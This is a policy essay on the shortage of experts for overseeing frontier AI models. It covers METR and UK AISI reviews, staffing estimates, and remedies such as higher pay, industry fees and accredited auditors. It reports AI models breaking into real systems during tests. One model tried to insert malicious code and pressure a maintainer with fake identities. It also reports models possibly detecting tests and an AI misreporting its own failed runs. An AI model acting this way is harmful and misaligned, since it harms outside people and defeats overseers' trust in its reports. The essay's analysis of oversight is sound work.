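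## How a shortage of experts limits the scrutiny of AI models

A tester with no conflict of interest can still miss a dangerous flaw if she lacks the right skill or runs out of time. A full review of a frontier model requires several kinds of expert, and most overseers have too few to examine more than some of the major releases in depth. More staff would not solve every problem. In 2026, METR had to leave out much of the evidence behind its conclusions about Anthropic. That same year, UK AISI had both staff and access, but it took up to three days to notice that a model it was testing had attacked a real software project.

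### The steps of a review

Reviewers first choose which risks to study. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that act against people's intentions (misalignment), AI that automates AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Choosing well takes specialists in each danger and someone who knows how a lab uses its models day to day. Without them, reviewers may test whatever is easiest to measure and miss a more serious risk. METR (2026) found a gap of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, which considered whether a model could completely automate AI research but not whether one could greatly speed it up before then.

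Engineers then build the tests. A hacking test may simulate a company network with a protected file for the model to find. A small mistake in the set-up can spoil the result or do real damage. One of Anthropic's partners built hacking tests in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. In four incidents, Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

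The next step is to get the model to show its full ability, which researchers call elicitation. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a tester who tries once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail, while one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success. Most people with experience of frontier models work at the labs. A tester with little of that experience will probably underestimate what the model can do and write a reassuring report.

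Interpreting test results takes knowledge of statistics and a lot of patience with transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. A model that behaves well in all 43 runs of a test could still misbehave in up to about 7% of runs in the long term, at the usual 95% confidence level. It could also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The UK's AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance than what the model can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for this harder kind of test. A reviewer who doesn't know this research could easily assume that a model that behaves well in a test will do so elsewhere.

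Reviewers also have to check the lab's own argument that the model is safe. Anthropic's case on misalignment runs to more than 65 pages and rests on eight main claims, one of which is that the company has considered enough threats. Reviewers need to be able to tell which claims support the conclusion and which would overturn it if they were false. When METR reviewed the earlier report, it found problems with a staff survey that Anthropic had partly relied on to judge how well its model could do research. The sample was small, the answer options were crude, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

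Finally, deciding what to do about the findings takes legal and policy judgement as well as technical knowledge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official who read only the first finding might do nothing, although an early warning is useful because it comes while the risk is still low. Anthropic, not METR, decides whether to take extra precautions.

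### How many models overseers can review

A simple sum gives a rough idea of an overseer's capacity:

reviews per year = (staff × working weeks × share of time on reviews) ÷ person-weeks per review

METR's November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took roughly 28 person-weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for just over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict had to review the person's work.

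METR's study covered one question about one company. A full review might cover four topics: misalignment, automated research, hacking, and biological and chemical weapons. If each took as much work as METR's study, the review would take 112 person-weeks.

The table below assumes that each person works 44 weeks a year and spends half of that time on reviews. It also counts everyone in the EU AI Office's AI Safety unit as technical staff. Both assumptions are probably generous. The table leaves out CAISSI because there is no reliable public count of its staff.

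| Overseer | Technical staff | Single-question studies a year | Full reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 27 | 21 | 5 |
| UK AISI | 100 | 79 | 20 |
| EU AI Office, AI Safety unit | 40 | 31 | 8 |

The labs release about 20 major models a year at their recent pace. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026). By 26 November, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon were also out, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) had tested them in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. That is at least five releases by three companies in less than three months, not counting Chinese models or models that the labs use only internally.

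On these assumptions, METR could fully review a quarter of the major releases and the EU AI Office about 40%. To review them all, METR would need about 102 technical staff, nearly four times as many as it has. In theory, UK AISI has just enough staff to review all 20. If its staff spent a quarter of their time on reviews instead of half, it could review only ten.

The sum also wrongly treats staff as interchangeable. If only eight of UK AISI's 100 technical staff could run the biological and chemical tests, and those tests took 28 person-weeks for each model, the institute could complete about six full reviews a year, and the other 92 people could not speed this up. An overseer's capacity therefore depends on its scarcest speciality, and losing two or three of those specialists can reduce it far more than the total headcount suggests.

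Deadlines make the shortage worse. The voluntary US process gives the government a model for up to 30 days. Finishing 112 person-weeks of work in four weeks would take 28 full-time people, more than METR's whole technical team. Doing the same work on two models that arrived within days of each other, as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did, would take 56 people.

An overseer can cover more models by examining each one less closely. If three people spent two weeks on each safety report, a review would take only six person-weeks, and METR could publish 99 a year. The number of published reviews is therefore a poor measure of whether an overseer has enough staff.

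### METR and the evidence Anthropic withheld

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic was fairly light, and its main weakness was a lack of access rather than staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

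The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled university reviewer, reading only the public version, would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably, and hiring more such reviewers would not have corrected that.

More METR staff would not have helped much either, because they would have read the same document. A year earlier, Anthropic had supplied further non-public evidence and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review, but it did not do so and removed nothing from the text.

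METR had much better access for its November study, but it still lacked authority. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A regulator with legal powers could have insisted on completing the check.

There is no reliable way to answer some questions about AI safety, however many people work on them. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She also finds the labs' safety claims too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses, finding creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

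If Cotra is right, overseers are short of people who can invent new methods, and staff trained to follow a checklist would be of little use. Withholding evidence makes the shortage worse, because when evidence is published, researchers who don't work for an overseer can check the work for free. Cotra points out that publishing evidence also lets outsiders judge whether the evaluators are any good.

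### UK AISI's test that reached real people

UK AISI had plenty of staff and access when one of its tests went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models on simulated networks in July 2026, in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge to approve it, but that person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

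The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and left the companies' safety filters off to see what the models could do at their most capable. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test. On 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, the security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within about an hour.

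More than 100 technical staff did not prevent any of this. Another expert might have questioned the internet setting, but only if it was someone's job to recheck old decisions. AISI doesn't blame a staff shortage, and its remedies are tighter internet controls, live monitoring and extra checks on test design. The monitoring and extra checks will take staff time in every future test, so each review will need more person-weeks.

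The incident also shows why outside testing is valuable. UK AISI reported that it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic had found other break-ins in its own tests, but a company might have had less reason to publicise the behaviour that UK AISI discovered.

Understanding what had happened took far longer than stopping it. UK AISI and Anthropic both published further analyses on 23 October, twelve weeks after the discovery. AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but the model did not attack less often. This counted against the most reassuring explanation, that the model had thought everything in the test was simulated. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment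 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The replay is good but not conclusive evidence against the reassuring explanation, because the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. They may be safer or just better at recognizing tests. It takes experts to determine which, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 before either analysis came out.

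One sign of a shortage of experts is that a government institute and two of the largest labs were all turning to METR, a small organisation with its own research to do. UK AISI wanted METR to review the incident independently. METR had already investigated an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had signed it up for an initial eight weeks to study the four break-ins by Claude.

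### The EU AI Office's requests for information

The EU AI Office has the authority that METR and UK AISI lack, but it has fewer experts than UK AISI to use it. It sent requests for information in August 2026, the month enforcement began. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a request must include its purpose, what the company must provide and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company that refuses or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

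The office can use these powers to get documents, but its staff still have to understand them. A lab could send thousands of accurate pages that contain little about its weakest safeguards, and only a reader who knew the subject well would notice the gap. A lawyer can tell that a company has left a question blank, but not that it has answered with the wrong kind of test. A generalist would probably also miss details like the miscounted survey answer and the withheld monitoring examples.

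A mistake at this stage can also end the inquiry, because the office may have to explain what is missing from the documents before it can test the model. The panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a risky model, but its members have other jobs.

It is too early to tell whether the office's staffing has weakened these first requests. If the office had to narrow a request or leave an answer unread because nobody with the right knowledge was free, that would be evidence that it had. A slow or timid response would be weaker evidence, since the Commission might also hold back for legal or political reasons.

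### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator with too few experts may have to let companies check themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, has long authorised some employees of manufacturers to certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 people.

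Boeing added software to the plane that could automatically push its nose down based on a single sensor. During development, the company made the software much more powerful, but key FAA engineers did not know about the change. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

In 2019, a panel of international aviation regulators that the FAA had asked to review the approval found that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. The panel did not object to delegation itself. A regulator can safely delegate routine work only if its own experts can recognise what isn't routine, so a shortage of experts does the most damage when it leaves nobody to decide what the company may check for itself.

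Knowledge inside Boeing did not make up for this. The Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had the right skills, but Boeing paid them. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that some of them knew of a worrying simulator test and had not told the agency. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported undue pressure.

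Boeing's case resembles that of an AI lab that writes its own safety report for a small overseer to read. But Boeing's authorised employees had a formal duty to the FAA, whereas a lab's safety staff normally work only for the lab. In that respect, AI oversight is weaker than the system that failed at Boeing. METR's embedded evaluators are closer to the opposite arrangement, because they work inside the lab but for an outside organisation.

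The comparison with the FAA is also misleading in some ways. Aviation had detailed safety standards and decades of accident data, which frontier AI lacks, so investigators could say fairly precisely what the FAA should have noticed. The FAA could refuse to approve a plane, and it grounded the MAX after the second crash, while UK AISI and METR can't stop a lab from using a model. Regulators also have time to learn an airliner's design because it stays much the same for years, whereas Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 within three months.

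### Whether AI tools can replace missing experts

AI models already do a lot of the technical work that overseers find hard to staff. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks by November 2026. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

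In Epoch AI's tests the same month, AI looked much less ready to replace a researcher. Epoch gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and analysing data, and graded the results by hand as it would an employee's. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average and Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

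*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A tool that made the same mistake in a test of hacking ability could make a dangerous model look harmless.

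The two sets of results are compatible. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that METR can check, and Hong and colleagues also found that AI did better on clearly defined work than on work that needs judgement. Building a test is often clearly defined work, but choosing which risk to test for and interpreting the result usually need judgement. AI tools could therefore save an overseer's engineers a lot of time and still leave the overseer short of people to supervise the tools.

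Epoch's tests cover only one organisation's work, judged by that organisation's standards, and the models are improving quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Some parts of a safety review will probably be partly automated soon too.

AI tools are already essential for reading transcripts. After finding the four break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. At five minutes each, reading those 9.2 million would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work, and no overseer could hire enough people to do it.

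But an earlier AI-run search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained one of the four incidents. Even if a tool reads every transcript it is given, its result can be false if nobody checks that the set is complete.

An overseer that relies on AI tools also has to decide how far to trust them. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. This is an easy way to get a second reading, but if Claude has a hidden flaw, its review may share it. An overseer could use a rival company's model instead, but it would still depend on a lab for its main tool. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that makes them less reliable as reviewers.

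The labs also have better tools than the overseers. In mid-July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model, which it called Model 2. If a lab keeps a new model to itself for 3.6 months and METR's trend in task length holds, its researchers have a tool that can handle tasks twice as long as the best public model can. An overseer with access only to public models would be checking the lab's work with a weaker tool than the lab used to produce it.

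Better models also make expert reviews more expensive. To judge how hard a task is, evaluators often pay skilled people to attempt it. If three people attempt each of 50 tasks, one-hour tasks take 150 hours of expert time, while 27-hour tasks take 4,050 hours, or more than two years of work for one person. Findings go out of date faster too. METR spent eleven weeks on its November study, and on the same trend, the longest task a leading model could handle would have grown by about 60% in that time.

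## Which measures can bring expertise into oversight

Higher pay is the most direct way to bring experts into oversight, and experiments in Mexico and Zambia suggest that a better offer can attract more capable people without deterring those who want to serve the public. But neither experiment involved competing with a private employer that paid many times more. Governments can also charge labs for oversight, borrow experts for a year or two, pay outside organisations to run tests, or require labs to produce more of the evidence themselves.

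### Higher public pay

In 2011, Mexico's government recruited 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) used the drive as an experiment. Adverts at 65 randomly chosen sites offered 5,000 pesos a month, about $500, while those at the other 41 offered 3,750. Applicants sat a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and commitment to public service.

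The higher wage attracted better candidates on all three measures. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, reports that their IQ scores were 0.19 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average applicant to about the 58th percentile. They had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service. The higher wage also raised the share of people who accepted a job offer from 43% to 58%, and it almost eliminated their reluctance to take jobs far from home. Better pay might help the EU AI Office persuade people to move to Brussels.

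The experiment did not test whether the more capable recruits did better work. Both wages were also close to the 4,276 pesos that applicants already earned on average. The same one-third raise would bring UK AISI's top salary to £193,000, still only a fifth of Anthropic's average cost per employee.

Dal Bó and colleagues estimated a labour supply elasticity of about 2, meaning a 1% rise in pay brings in about 2% more recruits. If the same held in AI oversight, an overseer with 100 technical staff on £145,000 each could hire ten more by raising pay 5%. But it would have to give existing staff the rise too, so its salary bill would go up by £2.2 million, or about £225,000 for each extra person. This is one reason governments prefer special allowances for a few jobs, as at UK AISI, rather than higher pay for everyone.

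The Zambian experiment followed recruits into their jobs. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, 2020) worked with the government as it hired health workers for 167 rural communities. In half of the 48 districts, posters invited people to serve their community, and in the other half to "boost your career" in the civil service. Everyone hired then had the same training and career prospects, so any difference in their work should have come from who had applied.

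The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants seemed slightly less committed to their communities on average, although that difference could be due to chance. The highest-ranked applicants showed no difference in commitment. Ashraf and colleagues explain that very able people have good alternatives, so they apply for a modest public job only if they care about it. Because the hiring panels mostly chose able candidates, they did not have to trade ability against commitment.

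The health workers who had answered the career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. This is unusually good evidence that attracting different people can improve a public service. However, the posters advertised careers, not higher pay, and about half of the people qualified to apply had no paid work, whereas AI researchers have many more options. The paper also cites a study in which the prospect of higher earnings put off public-spirited applicants for a job at a non-profit. Independent evaluators that offer higher pay could have the same problem.

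Overseers could copy the career offer cheaply. The EU AI Office's six-year limit instead prevents specialists from building a long career there. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, Kalmenovitz found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with more to gain from promotion worked on more enforcement cases, especially cases of serious misconduct.

### The SEC's pay rise after 2002

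The SEC is a closer comparison because it competes with rich private employers for staff. More than 1,300 employees, over 40% of its staff, left in the four years before its pay reform, according to the SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation*. Senior lawyers were leaving for private offers of $185,000 to $250,000, and other financial regulators paid up to 40% more for similar work. More law students refused SEC job offers than accepted them.

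A 2002 law let the SEC match the other regulators' pay. Government Executive's *Lawmaker offers to broker deal with OMB on SEC pay raises* (2002) reported that the SEC's chairman estimated that doing so fully would cost another $76 million the following year. That was about $25,000 for each of the agency's 3,000 employees.

Staff turnover at the SEC fell from 13.8% in 2000 to 6.3% in 2004, then rose to 7.5% in 2005, according to *A Few Highlights of the SEC's 2005 Annual Report* (2005). But it had already dropped to 8.5% in 2001, before the reform, as the technology boom ended and a smaller temporary pay rise took effect. The new pay scale can therefore explain only a small part of the fall.

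*Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that SEC staff were much more satisfied with their pay than in 2001 but less satisfied with their supervisors and the appraisal system. The survey left out anyone hired in the previous three years, so it could not show whether better pay had attracted different people. According to the GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006), the SEC still struggled to fill accounting jobs, even though its budget had grown by 39% in 2003 and paid for more than 842 new posts.

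Matching other regulators' pay may also have been the wrong goal. Between 1990 and 2006, 86% of employees who voluntarily left the financial regulators left the federal government altogether, according to GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007). Very few moved from one financial regulator to another. Similarly, matching UK AISI's pay would do little to help an AI overseer keep staff if they are leaving for labs.

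The form of a pay rise matters as well as its size. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) studied nine financial regulators, including the SEC, that linked pay more closely to performance between 1981 and 2006. Voluntary departures rose by 43% to 57% compared with agencies that had not yet changed. Staff also produced many more regulatory documents, which probably made them more attractive to private employers. Those who left after the reforms had starting salaries in their new jobs 53% to 69% higher than those of comparable leavers from other agencies.

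The people most likely to stay were those who had taken large pay cuts to join. An overseer that rewarded its best testers with bonuses might therefore get more work from them but lose them sooner. This is compatible with the SEC's low turnover in 2004 and 2005, because Chen and colleagues compared agencies and averaged the results over nine of them, while the SEC raised its general pay at the same time. GAO also found that the SEC had given rises even to the few employees with unacceptable ratings, so its link between pay and performance was weak.

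Better pay and a larger staff did not guarantee good supervision. The SEC examined Bernard Madoff's investment firm in 2004 and 2005 and investigated it in 2006, but it missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history. Its inspector general later partly blamed the examiners' inexperience. In fiscal year 2025, when the new administration offered incentives to leave, about 18% of the SEC's staff left despite the high pay, GAO reported in 2026.

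### What 100 technical staff would cost

About 100 technical staff could fully review the 20 or so major models that labs release each year, on the assumptions used earlier. Their cost to a British overseer would be:

annual cost = 100 × (salary + employer pension contribution + employer National Insurance)

In the table below, the pension contribution stays at UK AISI's current £21,600 a person. The last column shows how long Anthropic's personnel budget would last at the third-quarter 2026 spending rate of about £14 million a day.

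| Pay level | Cost per person | 100 staff for a year | Days of Anthropic's personnel costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's top salary, £145,000 | £188,000 | £19 million | 1.3 |
| Twice that salary, £290,000 | £354,000 | £35 million | 2.5 |
| £500,000 | £596,000 | £60 million | 4.3 |
| Anthropic's average | £970,000 | £97 million | 7 |
| OpenAI's London average | £2.3 million | £230 million | 16 |

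A government could pay 100 testers the average Anthropic employee's pay for a year with what Anthropic spends on its staff in a week. The team would cost less than OpenAI spent, on average, in a day and a half in 2025, when its total spending was $34 billion.

The £97 million is more than UK AISI's entire budget of about £60 million, and it doesn't include any computing power. Ministers would also have to defend paying testers more than five times the prime minister's salary. A rise to £290,000 would be easier to defend and would cost about £17 million a year more than paying all 100 testers the current maximum. It would probably help most with recruiting people who already want to join but have a mortgage or children to support, but it would not outbid a lab for someone who mainly wants money.

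### The House bill on the federal testing centre

In the United States, a House bill would write the federal testing centre into law and double its funding. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and it then awaited a vote by the full House. The bill authorises up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress has to provide the money separately.

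Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman also favoured a higher amount and promised to work on it. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

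If half of the centre's budget went on staff paid at the General Schedule ceiling, plus 30% for benefits, a budget of $20 million would pay for 39 people and one of $100 million would pay for 195. The larger budget would exceed UK AISI's. But the cap on experts could matter more than the budget, because the centre might have enough money to hire people but not be allowed to.

Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a future administration to abolish. That might reassure recruits after a year in which the centre lost two directors, although a law that authorises funding would not prevent further dismissals.

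### Charging the industry

Industry fees could pay for more staff without taking money from other public services. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company pays when it applies for approval and gets no refund if the FDA refuses. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the law.

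User fees from drug companies allowed the FDA to increase its drug review staff by about three-quarters in the first eight years. A 2002 GAO report, *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter et al., 2003) concluded that staff numbers mattered more than whether the money came from companies or taxpayers. Congress could therefore have had much the same benefit by using taxpayer money, but for years it had not funded the additional reviewers.

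Fees did not solve the FDA's retention problem. GAO found that the agency's reviewers were still leaving at a higher rate than staff in similar jobs at other agencies.

Researchers disagree about whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. GAO found that safety problems later led to the withdrawal of about 3.5% of the drugs the FDA approved in the eight years after the law, compared with 3.1% in the eight years before. So few drugs are withdrawn that this difference means little. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later than those approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but the researchers found the same pattern after making corrections.

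*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if the fees are blamed for the harm from every drug that companies later withdrew, the loss was at most about 56,000 years. These estimates strongly support fast drug reviews, but they are weaker support for fast AI reviews, because delaying a medicine leads to deaths more directly than delaying a chatbot does.

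The deadlines seem more dangerous than the fees. An AI overseer could charge labs without promising them a quick decision. It should also be free to spend the fees on monitoring models after release, since users often discover new abilities then. The FDA at first lacked that freedom, because the law did not let it use fees to monitor drugs already on sale. Congress relaxed that rule in 2002 and removed it in 2007.

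Dependence on the industry is harder to avoid. Fees from drug companies now provide around two-thirds of the FDA's budget for human drugs, and the agency has to bargain with those companies. Setting AI labs' fees by a fixed formula in law would give the labs fewer chances to demand something in return.

If labs split the cost of the 100 testers equally across 20 major models, the fee per model would be about £940,000 at UK AISI's top salary and £4.9 million at Anthropic's average cost. By comparison, the FDA charges more than $4 million (about £3 million) for a full drug application. But a fee for each release would tempt labs to call a new model a minor update or keep it for internal use. An annual charge based on revenue or computing power would be harder to avoid.

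The European Commission already charges very large online platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, but it has no such power under the AI Act. An AI fee copied from the platform fee would exempt companies that make no profit, because the law caps each company's share at 0.05% of its worldwide net income. OpenAI made a large loss in 2025, so it would have paid nothing. In September 2025, an EU court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act.

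### Borrowing experts for a short time

Many researchers who would not give up a lab career might spend a year or two in government. A secondment lets them keep their job, and a fellowship gives them a fixed term and often a cohort. Both bring in recent knowledge of how labs work, which permanent staff gradually lose.

Short postings use up much of their time on training. A researcher who needs three months to learn the tools and rules spends a quarter of a one-year posting doing so, but only an eighth of a two-year posting. Someone on secondment from a lab also has a conflict of interest, since she expects to go back. Donor-funded fellowships can have a similar problem. The Horizon Institute for Public Service drew criticism in 2023 for placing AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies with money from a foundation that had once funded OpenAI.

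The US Tech Force is a much larger attempt. The Office of Personnel Management announced it in December 2025 and planned to place about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years. Salaries were to be roughly $150,000 to $200,000. About 25 partner companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to consider participants for jobs when their terms ended.

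Those terms are attractive to a young engineer, but they build the revolving door between government and industry into the programme. Early-career engineers could build test software and run models, but few could challenge a lab's account of how it trained a model. Agencies also want these recruits to modernise old computer systems. The number of recruits who join AI testing teams is therefore a much better measure of the programme's value to oversight than the total number recruited.

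In an emergency, a government may need experts faster than either approach can supply them. In November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a plan for bringing outside experts into the US government within days or weeks. The government might need them if, for example, someone stole a model's weights or a model began spreading across computer networks. The institute argues that a permanent staff of hundreds of specialists on competitive pay would be far too expensive, and that most people with current knowledge work outside government.

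The plan examines three existing ways to hire experts quickly. Each has an awkward gap:

| Route | Advantage | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The expert's employer can share the cost | Excludes people from for-profit companies, including the labs |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A | Allows a wider range of work | The employer cannot share the cost |

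Even these routes usually take three to six months. At the labs' current pace, if an agency began recruiting an expert when a model was released, the expert would probably start work after the model's successor came out.

Security clearance takes even longer. The Institute for Law & AI estimates several months for access to secret material and six months to more than a year for the most sensitive material. Someone on a one-year posting could finish before being cleared to see the evidence they came to assess. Most foreign researchers could not get a clearance, and past drug use may rule out or discourage some Americans, particularly in Silicon Valley. Few people will also sell their shares in a lab to do a few weeks of public service.

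The institute's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would choose and clear its members in advance, train them together and call them up in a crisis, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The delays would then come before a crisis, when they do less harm. The institute also proposes putting some experts on retainer, speeding up clearances and creating a new hiring route for people from companies.

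A reserve corps would be less effective in the crisis that matters most to oversight, an emergency caused by one lab's model. The people who understood the model best would work for that lab, which would want to keep them at work there, and the government would have reason to doubt their independence. Reservists from rival labs, universities and evaluators would be more useful as judges, provided they had trained on that lab's systems beforehand. A corps that meets only in emergencies also can't do the routine reviews that might prevent one.

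### Paying outside testers

Governments can contract with outside specialists when they can't hire their own. The AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, in six contracts on subjects such as hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. The winning firms aren't bound by the EU's pay scales, so they may be able to hire people the AI Office can't.

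Contracts work best when the buyer knows what to ask for. An office without a biologist may struggle to choose between two teams of biologists, or to notice that the team it hired ran an easy test. There are also few outside evaluators. METR already advises the AI Office, but its team is small, and EU work leaves it less time for work at labs. Contracts add expertise only if they are large and long enough for evaluators to recruit and train more people.

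Some proposals would instead create a market of private verifiers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) suggests that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. These regulators could pay well and develop better tests, but they might also compete for clients by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

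To prevent this, the Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026 a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. AI developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system, but the clearinghouse would assign their auditors. The Federation chose to rely on private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to leave federal agencies less independent and less expert.

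Excellent evidence for this kind of assignment comes from a very different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

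Another engineer can retest a chimney's smoke a week later, but repeating a measurement of an AI model is much harder because there is no agreed way to measure whether it would resist human control. The clearinghouse would need its own experts to check a sample of the audits. Otherwise, auditors could favor the labs in the hope of future consulting work, even if the labs hadn't picked them.

The opt-in fee is the proposal's weakest part. A lab with something to hide can stay out, while careful labs pay for everyone's auditors. Congress could make membership compulsory, or the government could refuse to buy models from companies outside the scheme. Accreditation could also shrink the supply of experts at first, if small research groups could not manage the paperwork.

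A clearinghouse could also assign embedded evaluators, so that labs no longer chose their own.

### Making labs prove their claims

An overseer needs fewer experts if the lab has to do more of the work. In American drug regulation, a 1962 law shifted work to the companies. Before then, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected, although the agency could delay the sale by finding the application incomplete. The law required companies to wait for approval and provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. The FDA mostly reviews companies' trials instead of running its own, which takes far fewer people.

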